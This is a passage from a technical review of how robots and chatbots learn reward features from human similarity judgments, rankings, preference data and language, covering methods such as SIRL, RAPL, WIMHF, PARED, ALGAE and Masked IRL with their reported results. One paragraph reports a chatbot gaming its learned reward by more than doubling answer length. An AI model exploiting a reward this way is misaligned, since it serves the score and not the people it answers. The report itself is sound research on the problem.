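When people compare Austria with Sweden, Hungary and Norway, Norway makes Sweden look Scandinavian, and Austria looks closer to Hungary. If Poland replaces Norway, Hungary looks like part of the communist bloc and Austria looks closer to Sweden. This example is striking, but the average shift across 20 such sets was 9 percentage points. In a similarity question about three trajectories, each path is part of the context for the other two, so the same pair may seem alike in one question and not in another. SIRL gives the pair a single distance, which can at best be a compromise. *Context Sensitivity Improves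 Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that sensitivity to context improves alignment for images. But if distances changed with context, the robot would no longer have one fixed embedding on which to build its rewards.

According to Tversky, features shared by every item in a set don't help people sort the items, so they add little to similarity. If the arm carries the same full mug in every trajectory, people's answers can't reveal that fullness matters. So although nobody has to list the features, someone still has to decide what to vary across the trajectories.

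The wording of the question may also matter. Bobu and colleagues treat picking the two most similar trajectories as equivalent to picking the odd one out. Tversky and Gati gave people two pairs of countries, one pair better known than the other. One group chose the pair that was more similar, and another chose the pair that was more different. If the two questions were opposites, the percentages choosing the better-known pair would add up to 100. The percentages averaged 59.1% for similarity and 54.4% for difference, which add up to 113.5% (p < 0.01). People seem to give more weight to shared features when judging similarity. The experiment compared separate pairs, not three objects at once, so the effect on SIRL's questions is uncertain. Still, a study should keep to one wording.

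It is unclear how far this applies to robot arms. Tversky accepted that a space of a few dimensions may suit colours and tones, and height and distance from a laptop are more like those than like countries. *On the similarity of features* criticises his model, arguing that people identify features through judgments of similarity in the first place, so nobody can define them in advance or apart from a context. This argument supports asking people about similarity rather than listing features, but it doesn't support expecting one embedding to work in every situation.

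### Similarity without similarity judgments

SIRL's loss comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods that pull the embeddings of similar things together and push the others apart. In its best-known form, a program makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and treats them as similar. This needs no human answers, but the designer decides what doesn't matter by choosing the alterations. If cropping removes the laptop from a picture of the table, the network learns to ignore the laptop. Bobu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with alterations removing many irrelevant details with little human effort and people's judgments correcting the result. They didn't test this combination or compare SIRL with this kind of contrastive method.

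SARA, a method from Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, sounds much like SIRL but solves a different problem. It learns from ordinary preference labels. The method puts all the preferred trajectories in one set and all the rejected ones in another, then repeatedly splits each set at random into two groups. A network learns to give the two preferred groups similar vectors and the rejected groups different ones. Afterwards it turns the whole preferred set into one fixed vector, $z^*$, and the reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity between $z^*$ and the vector for the trajectory so far:

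$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*)$$

SARA uses similarity as the reward. If someone prefers low paths, its training draws all the low paths together, whether or not they pass over the laptop. SIRL should separate the low paths that pass over the laptop from those that don't, because another task may depend on the difference. When the person's preference changes, SARA needs new labels and a new $z^*$, while SIRL needs only a new reward on the same embedding. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also uses triplets to define how well a robot's representation matches a person's, but tunes the robot's image encoder with preferences.

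SARA tolerates wrong labels well. Rajaram and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the preference labels in six simulated control tasks. On one hopping-robot dataset, flipping 20% of the labels lowered SARA's score only from 84.7 to 82.9, while a standard Bradley-Terry method fell from 74.5 to 49.8. SARA did better than that method in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate (p = 0.0065, though this treats four versions of each task as separate). With correct labels, SARA sometimes did much worse than the best alternative. On another hopping-robot dataset, it scored 80.5 and the best alternative scored 108.1. These results favour pooling preferred examples when labels are unreliable, but they don't test whether the learned features are useful for any other preference.

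### Fewer and cheaper questions

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites a theoretical result that placing $n$ items in $d$ dimensions takes a number of triplets roughly proportional to $n\,d\log n$. The study used about 2,500 judgments for 46 words in two dimensions, which is five times $n\,d\log_2 n$. At the same rate, 10,000 arm trajectories in six dimensions would need about 4 million. SIRL can learn from around 1,000 because it doesn't place each trajectory separately. Its network calculates a trajectory's position from its states, so a judgment about three trajectories also moves similar ones. This reduction depends on the network treating the right trajectories as similar, which is what it is being trained to do.

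Careful selection of triplets can reduce the number of judgments needed, even before any answers are known. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) needed judgments about 250 videos, which form 31,125 pairs and over 2.5 million triplets. Each triplet contains three pairs, so about 10,400 triplets could in principle include every pair once. The researchers repeatedly picked the triplet with the most pairs not yet included, until they had included every pair.

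An active method would also use the answers so far. Once the network places two trajectories 0.2 apart and both 0.9 from the third, the expected answer adds nothing to the loss. A triplet with distances of 0.48, 0.5 and 0.9 is more informative, because the network can't predict which pair the person will choose. But the features often conflict in near-ties like this, and questions with conflicting features are also the hardest to answer.

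*Beyond Labels* (2026) addresses a similar trade-off for people teaching a classifier. Its algorithm chooses between questions, such as ranking several items or selecting the best example, by weighing the information each would give against the effort it takes to answer. For trajectories, answering time could measure effort. Bobu and colleagues noticed that this time varied between triplets, and suggest using it to decide how much to trust an answer.

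They also propose building the embedding in rounds, with each round's questions focusing on features the robot has begun to identify. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does something comparable for preferences. In its simulated coffee task, the robot picks the comparisons it expects to learn most from and directs the person's attention to the features that earlier data left uncertain. A robot could likewise ask which two paths are most alike in how they pass the laptop. That would spare people the trade-off, but the robot would need a name for the feature, and SIRL was meant to make naming features unnecessary.

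Triplets take the least effort to collect when people produce them while doing something else. Dennler and colleagues used the same two-anchor loss for their home robot, but formed triplets from what people tried and what they ignored. If someone tries 10 of 100 sounds, any two of those 10 count as more alike than either is to a sound they ignored, and any two ignored sounds count as more alike than either is to one they tried. Ten actions, each taking about nine seconds, therefore give 44,100 triplets.

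Most of these triplets repeat the same information, and many must be wrong. A person may ignore one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too sad, even if the two are not alike. What people try also depends on what they like, so the data are closer to task input than SIRL's are. The embeddings still did well in the tests described earlier, but Dennler and colleagues did not compare them with SIRL. They also expect the method to work less well for people who already know their robot, who have less reason to explore.

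## Finding the relevant features in pretrained networks

The earlier methods trained small networks from scratch on feature traces and similarity judgments. Engineers now usually build a robot or a chatbot on a large network already trained on millions of images or a great deal of text. Such a network may already encode the mug's distance from the laptop, the pattern of the tablecloth, and thousands of other details. People then only have to show the robot which of these features matter, and that should take less input than teaching the features themselves.

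### Why a network's features need not be a person's

People wouldn't have to teach features if pretraining already split a scene into the ones they use. A representation is *disentangled* if each dimension follows one independent factor, such as distance from a laptop or height. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee a disentangled representation.

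Suppose laptop distance, $x_1$, and height, $x_2$, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their scaled sum and difference, the mixtures $u$ and $v$ from the previous section, are then also independent and have the same distribution. A network that stores $u$ and $v$ can generate the same images, equally often, as one that stores $x_1$ and $x_2$, so we can't tell from unlabelled images which pair is right, however many we have. The theorem shows more generally that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many such alternatives in which every new dimension depends on every original factor.

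A linear reward can undo this mixture, but the theorem also covers mixtures that it can't. Suppose a network reverses the signs of both features whenever $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is above 3.36, which happens only in unusual situations. The new pair has the same distribution and loses no information. But the reversed cases exactly cancel the others, so neither new feature correlates with laptop distance, and the best linear estimate of that distance is its average. Real networks rarely learn anything like this because training tends to produce smoother functions. The theorem implies that a learner must rely on labels or on some built-in preference, such as one for smooth functions. But a preference for smooth functions doesn't identify what people care about.

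### Tuning an image network with preferences

The labels can come from people's preferences between videos. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) use such labels in a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). They start with ResNet-18, an image network trained to name the objects in a large collection of photographs. They replace its last layer with a linear one that outputs 32 numbers per video frame, and train only that layer.

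A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. RAPL treats the ranking as a statement about similarity, namely that the middle video is more like the best one than the worst video is. If $d$ is the distance between two videos, the model gives this statement the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})}}{e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{middle})} + e^{-d(\text{best},\,\text{worst})}}$$

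With distances of 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the last layer to make the person's rankings as probable as possible. RAPL then freezes the network and rewards the robot for staying close to videos of preferred behaviour.

Both steps need a distance between whole videos, and RAPL uses *optimal transport*, which calculates the cheapest way to turn one collection into another. If each video has $T$ frames, each frame carries a weight of $1/T$. A plan $\mu$ specifies how much weight to move from each frame of the first video to each frame of the second, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit between two frames:

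$$d(o, o') = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t,\,t'} \mu_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi(o_t),\, \phi(o'_{t'})\big)$$

Suppose the network returned only the mug's distance from the laptop in centimetres, and the transport cost were the weight moved times the number of centimetres it moves. A preferred video has three frames, at 20, 50 and 30, and the robot's video has frames at 20, 30 and 40. The optimal plan moves 20 to 20, 30 to 30 and 40 to 50, so a third of the weight moves 10 centimetres and the total transport cost is about 3.3. For a direct path with frames at 20, 5 and 30, it would be 15.

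The reward for each of the robot's frames is minus its share of the cost. In the first case, the third frame gets −3.3 and the other two get zero, so the robot learns when it should have stayed farther away. In the experiments, RAPL compared each of the robot's attempts with the closest of ten videos of expert behaviour.

The example also shows that this distance ignores the order of the frames. The robot reached its widest point one frame late without penalty, and a preferred video played backwards would be at a distance of zero from the original. This matters little when a robot pushes objects to a goal, because the objects can't start there, but it would matter if someone wanted a cup rinsed before it was filled.

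A ranking is also not quite a similarity judgment. Take the first person in the mug example, with weights of 4 on distance and −1 on height, and three paths:

| Path | Laptop distance | Height | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Worst | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

By their features, the best path is closer to the worst (0.3 apart) than to the middle one (0.8 apart). To fit the ranking, RAPL has to scale down height relative to distance. The resulting features would suit the second person rather badly, because that person mainly cares about height.

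### Simulations and a real arm

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal area together instead of one at a time. A simulated person ranked 150 sets of three videos. Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with *direct reward prediction*, the standard approach of training the network to score each image so that the scores fit the rankings. This baseline used the same rankings and ResNet-18 as RAPL, and also trained only the last layer. The other baselines used the optimal-transport reward with networks that had not learned from the person.

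The table shows the average rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one, over 100 videos. In the cluttered task, the person wanted only the oblong objects moved, and colour was a distraction. In the last column, the person had ranked videos of one make of arm, and the researchers applied the learned reward to a different make.

| Source of the reward | Two objects | Cluttered table | Different arm |
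|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 trained on photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 trained on videos and language | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Network trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The researchers then trained robots on these rewards. With two objects, RAPL's robot succeeded roughly 70% of the time, about as often as a robot trained on the true reward, while none of the baselines got much above 10%. Another baseline, which learned from 500 demonstrations to recognise progress towards the goal, also failed because pushing one object at a time looks like progress too. Doubling the number of rankings to 300 improved direct reward prediction, but it still did much worse than RAPL.

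Using fewer rankings also preserved much of the success rate. According to the follow-up paper, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, it fell from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

These tests were easier than learning in a real home would be. The researchers used the true reward to choose videos that covered the whole range from bad to good, which nobody could do for a real person. The robot's controller also received the exact positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on images. ResNet-18 is small by today's standards, so the near-zero correlations don't show that a current network would need as much tuning.

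The follow-up tested RAPL on a real robot arm with rankings from a person. The arm had learned each of three tasks from 100 varied demonstrations, and it often did them in a way the user disliked, such as gripping a cup by its inside. The user ranked only 20 sets of videos per task. The researchers then used RAPL's reward to rank 200 more automatically, and trained the arm on those with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred behaviour more likely without separately searching for high reward. The user judged the arm in 15 arrangements of each task, and the table gives the share of good results.

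| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Needing fewer rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task takes about a day, according to the researchers. RAPL improves greatly on the original behaviour, but its lead over direct prediction with 60 rankings is less certain, since a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts out of 15.

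### Why preferences worked here

In the simulations of the previous section, networks trained on preferences often gave worse features than untrained ones. Those simulations tested whether features learned from some people's preferences would help with new preferences, whereas RAPL's reward served the same preference that had shaped its features, so the two results need not contradict each other. For example, a network that gives height little weight in its features because one person barely minds it would still work for that person's reward, but it would not help with the preferences of someone who cares about height.

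RAPL also started from much better features. The earlier networks had to learn everything from 2,037 raw numbers, whereas ResNet-18 already condensed each image into 512 features, and RAPL only had to learn how to combine them. Tuning only the last layer raised the correlation between the network's rewards and the true reward from −0.09 to 0.59. The information about the objects must therefore already have been in the network, in a form that a linear map could extract, but other details had dominated the distances between images.

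But direct reward prediction had the same starting point and mostly failed, so the way RAPL uses preferences must matter as well. A ranking of three videos has six possible outcomes, so 150 rankings carry at most about 390 bits. Direct prediction has to learn from these rankings how good every possible image is. Maps of which parts of the image most influenced the features it learned highlighted the robot's arm and the background. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn which differences between videos matter, and it learns what good behaviour looks like from the ten expert videos.

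Those videos are extra human input that direct prediction didn't receive. The videos alone aren't enough, because the untuned networks also had them and did no better. It remains unclear how much of RAPL's advantage comes from treating rankings as similarities and how much from combining rankings with demonstrations. The researchers could have tested this by applying the optimal-transport reward to the features that direct prediction learned.

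### One encoder for a whole population

RAPL has to retune its features for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, published in July 2026, avoids this by using the same frozen encoder for everyone. The encoder is trained without labels. It turns a robot's state and action into 128 numbers, and a second network learns to predict from them how the state will change at the next step. The researchers discard the second network after training.

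The experiments tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 simulated users per robot. Each user cared about three aspects of movement, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait, and weighted them differently. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad.

The method divides users into a fixed number of groups and fits one reward network, or *head*, for each group. It assigns each user to the head that best explains their labels, refits the heads, and repeats this eight times. The head for a small group could easily overfit, so each head also trains on everyone else's labels at a weight of 0.05. If a group has three of the 30 users and each user gives 50 labels, its head trains on the group's 150 labels and on the other 1,350, which together count as about 68.

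With five groups, the method sorted users by their true weights much better than the alternatives. Its silhouette score was 0.54, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three true features. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

The experiment closest to a comparison with joint training replaced the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network. The paper doesn't specify how that network was trained, but presumably it learned from the users' labels, together with the heads. The table shows how well the resulting robots satisfied users on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

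| Simulated robot | Pretrained, frozen encoder | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.417 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.512 |

The pretrained encoder did better in every comparison, though the difference for HalfCheetah was tiny. This supports learning features first when each person gives few labels. The benefit of sharing rewards depends on how much data each person provides. With 10 to 50 labels per user, the grouped rewards for Hopper were far better than individual ones, but with 500 labels, individual rewards gave the highest average satisfaction.

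The users' preferences suited this encoder, because posture and gait affect how a robot's state will change. A preference about distance from a laptop might not suit it, because the laptop stays where it is. Its predicted change is always zero, so the encoder can ignore its position without making any errors, and no later label could then recover that information.

### Finding features in preference data

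Developers of language models have large collections of preferences, but often don't know which features of the answers explain them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present WIMHF, a method that extracts such features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This network rewrites a long vector as a combination of a few items from a learned list.

A pretrained text model first turns each of two answers into an embedding, and WIMHF subtracts one from the other. The autoencoder then describes this difference, $e$, with 32 numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{32}$. It keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero, so that on average only four remain. From these it reconstructs the difference:

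$$\hat e = b + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_{32} w_{32}$$

Training adjusts the directions $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat e$ as close to $e$ as possible. If one answer has more emojis and the other refuses the request, two of the numbers might be enough to describe the difference.

Sparsity is the kind of built-in preference that Locatello's theorem requires. If two answers differ only in emojis, a code with separate features for emojis and refusals needs one non-zero number to represent the difference. A code that stores the rotated mixtures $u$ and $v$ needs two, so sparsity favours the separate features. This works only for features that are usually absent. Every path of a robot arm has some height and some distance from the laptop, so both codes would need two non-zero numbers for nearly every path, and sparsity would favour neither.

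A language model next looks at five pairs with large values of each feature and describes in words what they have in common. A second model uses that description to judge up to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if its judgments don't match the numbers. For each remaining feature, they fit

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

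where $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, with $\beta_j$ as the weight on feature $j$.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven collections of preferences. The table lists some of the features they found and how much more or less often people choose an answer with each feature, after accounting for length.

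| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who pools such datasets therefore faces the conflicts that Dong and colleagues analysed.

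Together, the 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. So a short list of readable features accounts for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, and the rest depends on things not on the list.

The features can also be used to change a reward model. In most of the strongest examples of the refusal feature on LMArena, people chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that properly refused it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 strongest examples. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a standard safety test, up from 8.9% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss on other skills.

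They also kept the features fixed and fitted a personal weight for just one of them, whether an answer uses paragraphs or bullet points. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, against the overall trend. Fitting this single weight on 16 conversations per person gave a small gain, raising the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by about 1.1%.

### Did the raters use these features?

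A feature that predicts people's choices may only correlate with what they cared about. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked the features against the raters' own explanations, which the autoencoder had never seen. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model judged whether the rater's written reason matched any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the pairs, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four randomly chosen inactive features.

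The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features are related to the raters' reasons. But a third of the explanations matched features that weren't active, so either the judge was lenient or the descriptions are broad. People also explain their choices after the fact and may get the reason wrong. Three outside researchers rated all 47 predictive features they reviewed as interpretable, but an interpretable feature may have played no part in anyone's decision.

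Raters in Community Alignment disliked answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because it was irrelevant. Movva and colleagues conclude from the examples that these answers brought it up when the question had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned to penalise the sustainability feature would mark down even a good answer to someone who asked about sustainability.

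Researchers could settle such cases with an experiment in which people choose between two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they mention sustainability. The questions would include some where sustainability is relevant and some where it isn't. If the mention affected people's choices only when sustainability was irrelevant, the feature they were responding to wasn't sustainability itself.

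The same question applies to reward models that use sparse features internally. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one, SARM, which passes a language model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of the resulting features. An engineer can see which features raised a score and change a weight if people's preferences shift. This shows what the reward model relies on, but it is harder to establish what the raters relied on.

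### A reward on eight chosen features

A developer can also fix a short list of features in advance and learn only their weights, as early work on IRL did. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) do this for chatbots in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, using a method called PARED. They describe each answer by eight numbers: its helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, its length, and the share of it devoted to each of five topics.

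PARED learns from demonstrations, which here are answers written for adults or for children. It fits a simple classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that an answer is a demonstration rather than the chatbot's own, and uses $\log D$ as the reward. The classifier has a weight for each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features, which makes 44 weights that a person can inspect. As the chatbot improves, PARED keeps refitting the classifier to the chatbot's latest answers.

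The researchers trained a small chatbot on 4,000 demonstrations and compared its answers with those of the original model. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates exclude ties. The chatbot trained only to imitate the demonstrations won 79.0% of the time. Adding PARED after imitation raised this to 85.8%, while adding direct preference optimisation raised it to 82.0%. Rewarding the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8%, so PARED's learned weights helped this chatbot. With a second chatbot, however, the plain average won 75.9% of the time and PARED won 61.8%.

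The clearest result concerns answer length, a feature that probably should not have been on the list. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the classifier, the chatbot learned to write longer answers because they scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), and its win rate was only 58.1%. The cause was easy to find because the weights on length were large and positive. Refitting the classifier prevented the problem, since length stopped being a sign of a demonstration once the chatbot's answers became too long. Removing length from the list worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even without refitting.

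These experiments can't show whether the eight features are the ones people care about, because engineers chose the features and AI models wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. A language model could also have proposed some features in words. A short list can still include spurious features, but they are easier to find because someone can read all 44 weights, while a standard reward model has billions.

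## Using language to say which features matter

Feature traces and similarity judgments can take a person many minutes, whereas saying "keep the mug away from my laptop" takes a few seconds. If the robot's state consists of 19 numbers, only the six coordinates of the gripper and laptop might be relevant to that instruction. The robot can then ignore the other 13 numbers before it learns any weights. But people rarely say everything they care about, so several methods use a large language model to infer what they leave out.

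### Masking what the task doesn't need

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces language-guided abstraction (LGA), which starts from a command such as "bring me something to drink water out of". Software first lists the objects in the robot's view and their colours. GPT-4 then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the object the person wants could have each possible type and colour. Finally, the robot receives a masked image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0.

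The robot learns to imitate demonstrations from these masked images. It never learns a reward, but the method addresses the same problem of choosing features before learning what to do with them.

In the main tests, a simulated arm picked up, rotated and swept objects. A program provided the demonstrations. The 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures made 110 possible features. Across 13 scenarios, with 10 to 50 demonstrations each, robots with masked images succeeded more often on average than robots that received the full image and the command. In further tests, the robots with masked images also did better when the researchers changed the objects' colours or added an irrelevant object.

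Eighteen people also chose the relevant features, either from scratch or by correcting GPT-4's list. GPT-4's features led to about the same success rate as theirs, and correcting its list took people much less time than choosing from scratch (p < 0.001).

Three of the researchers decided which features were correct. Most of the commands tested whether GPT-4 could interpret phrases such as "a vowel with multiple colors" more than whether it could identify what someone cared about. GPT-4 made some mistakes, such as including plain yellow among the multicoloured textures. The researchers also mistakenly left the letter T off their own list of consonants.

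### Guessing the preference behind a change in behaviour

A person who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep away from electronics on the way to the bin. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for such preferences in demonstrations that the command can't explain. They search for two scenes that are identical after LGA's mask is applied, but where the person behaved differently.

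For example, someone might carry a mug straight over a magazine but around a laptop. The method gives GPT-4 a list of the objects in each scene and tells it that the person took different paths. GPT-4 then generates preferences that could explain the difference, with scores that add up to 1. The method uses the highest-scoring preference, such as "avoid electronics", to make a new mask.

If the scores are too evenly spread, which the researchers define as an entropy above 1, the robot asks the person instead. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the robot accepts the top guess. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28, so it asks.

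The first experiment used nine simulated scenarios in which the hidden preference was one most people share, such as avoiding a hot stove. The method tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation, but the improvement was significant in only four scenarios, even with one-sided tests.

Twelve people then described their own preferences, such as a favourite food. GPT-4's scores were more evenly spread for these tasks than for the earlier ones (p = 0.005), though the researchers chose the threshold of 1 after seeing this result. Robots trained on people's answers did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. Participants also found stating a preference much less effortful and frustrating than correcting a list of features (p < 0.001 for both).

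Peng and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, a person steered it around a drill but straight over a shirt. The robot then avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in training, and walked over a pair of trousers. A drill and a laptop look quite different, so the link between them, that both are electronic, came from GPT-4. But GPT-4 is given only the fact that the person's behaviour changed, not how, so it can't distinguish a narrow detour around the drill from a wide one.

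### Proposing features until the demonstrations make sense

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third method, ALGAE, which gives the language model the paths themselves and learns a reward. ALGAE alternates between asking GPT-4o for a missing feature and fitting weights with the maximum entropy method from the first section.

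The first person in the mug example has weights of 4 on laptop distance and −1 on height. Suppose there are four possible paths, combining a distance of 0.3 or 0.8 with a height of 0.2 or 0.7. The person gives eight demonstrations, of which seven stay far from the laptop and five stay low. The robot starts with height as its only feature.

The robot first fits a weight to height. Low paths are 5/3 times as common as high ones, and the heights differ by 0.5, so the weight is $-\ln(5/3)/0.5 \approx -1.0$. The two low paths now have the same reward, and the robot takes the shorter one, which passes close to the laptop. The method compares this path with a wide, low demonstration. Their laptop distances differ by 0.5, which exceeds the method's tolerance, so the reward is incomplete.

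GPT-4o then receives the coordinates along both paths, a description of the task and the list of known features, with a prompt to name one new feature that explains why the demonstration was better. If it names "horizontal distance from the laptop", for example, it is then prompted a second time to write code that calculates this distance from the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

The robot fits the weights again with the new feature included. Wide paths are seven times as common as direct ones, so the weight on distance is $\ln 7/0.5 \approx 3.9$, and the weight on height stays at −1.0. The path with the highest reward is now wide and low, like the demonstration, so the loop ends. If the person had also kept the cup unusually upright, this path would still differ from the demonstration, and the robot would ask for another feature.

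In the experiments, this check compared paths using the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having a person judge whether the robot's behaviour is right.

The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug, with one feature missing at a time. The table shows how good the resulting paths were after the researchers moved the relevant objects, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In the two middle columns, the language model had no demonstrations to compare and listed all its suggestions for relevant features at once.

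| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists the features | Language model sets features and weights | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Random paths scored between 0.34 and 0.38. ALGAE had a clear advantage for the laptop, but it did no better than the third column for distance from the person. Each figure averages only three runs. The prompt also described the cup as fragile and "at risk of slipping", which is a strong hint about height and uprightness. According to the researchers, the one-shot lists did worse because they included many irrelevant features.

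This problem was worse on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, where the language model on its own listed the robot's position relative to every object. A person operated the robot to give three demonstrations of each of three tasks. ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation, but the study did not test whether ordinary users could teach a robot this way.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole reward function as code, based on expert trajectories, and use an evolutionary search to improve it. They report accurate rewards for simulated robots, small grid worlds and tasks on a phone. As with ALGAE, an engineer can read the resulting code.

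### Combining an instruction with demonstrations

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) assume that each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number in the state as relevant or irrelevant. The robot could simply set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a feature masked by mistake would be gone for good. The researchers instead train the reward to ignore them by adding a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

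$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j}\,(1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th number is relevant and 0 if not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number. The penalty is how much the reward changes when only an irrelevant number changes.

In the kitchen example, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on laptop distance and uprightness explained every demonstration equally well. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, the mask marks uprightness as irrelevant. The noise averages 0.5, so the average penalty per state is 0 for (2, 0), 0.5 for (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 2). The robot can therefore use the instruction to identify the right weights without further demonstrations. If the mask is wrong, the robot can still learn to use a masked feature when the demonstrations provide enough evidence to outweigh the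 penalty.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm, using demonstrations from simulated people. There were 242 possible preferences, each combining wanting more, wanting less or not caring about each of five features. A model given the instruction but no masking needed up to 4.7 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with those from GPT-4o, especially as demonstrations increased.

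They also tried vague instructions, such as "stay away" or just "table". For these, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path to suggest what the person meant, and it was right 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurate the masks were. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were in fact relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask kept.

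| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, the masks never dropped anything relevant. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but also slightly more of the relevant ones, presumably because a wrong guess about what the person meant directs the mask to the wrong object. The rewards trained on clarified instructions also had an advantage, because the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of GPT-5's answers.

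Finally, two experts guided a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to pick a path, then measured how far that path fell short of the best one available. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than for the model without masking, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. This is good evidence that masks help with imperfect human demonstrations, but the experts weren't expressing their own preferences.

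### From stated objectives to measurable features

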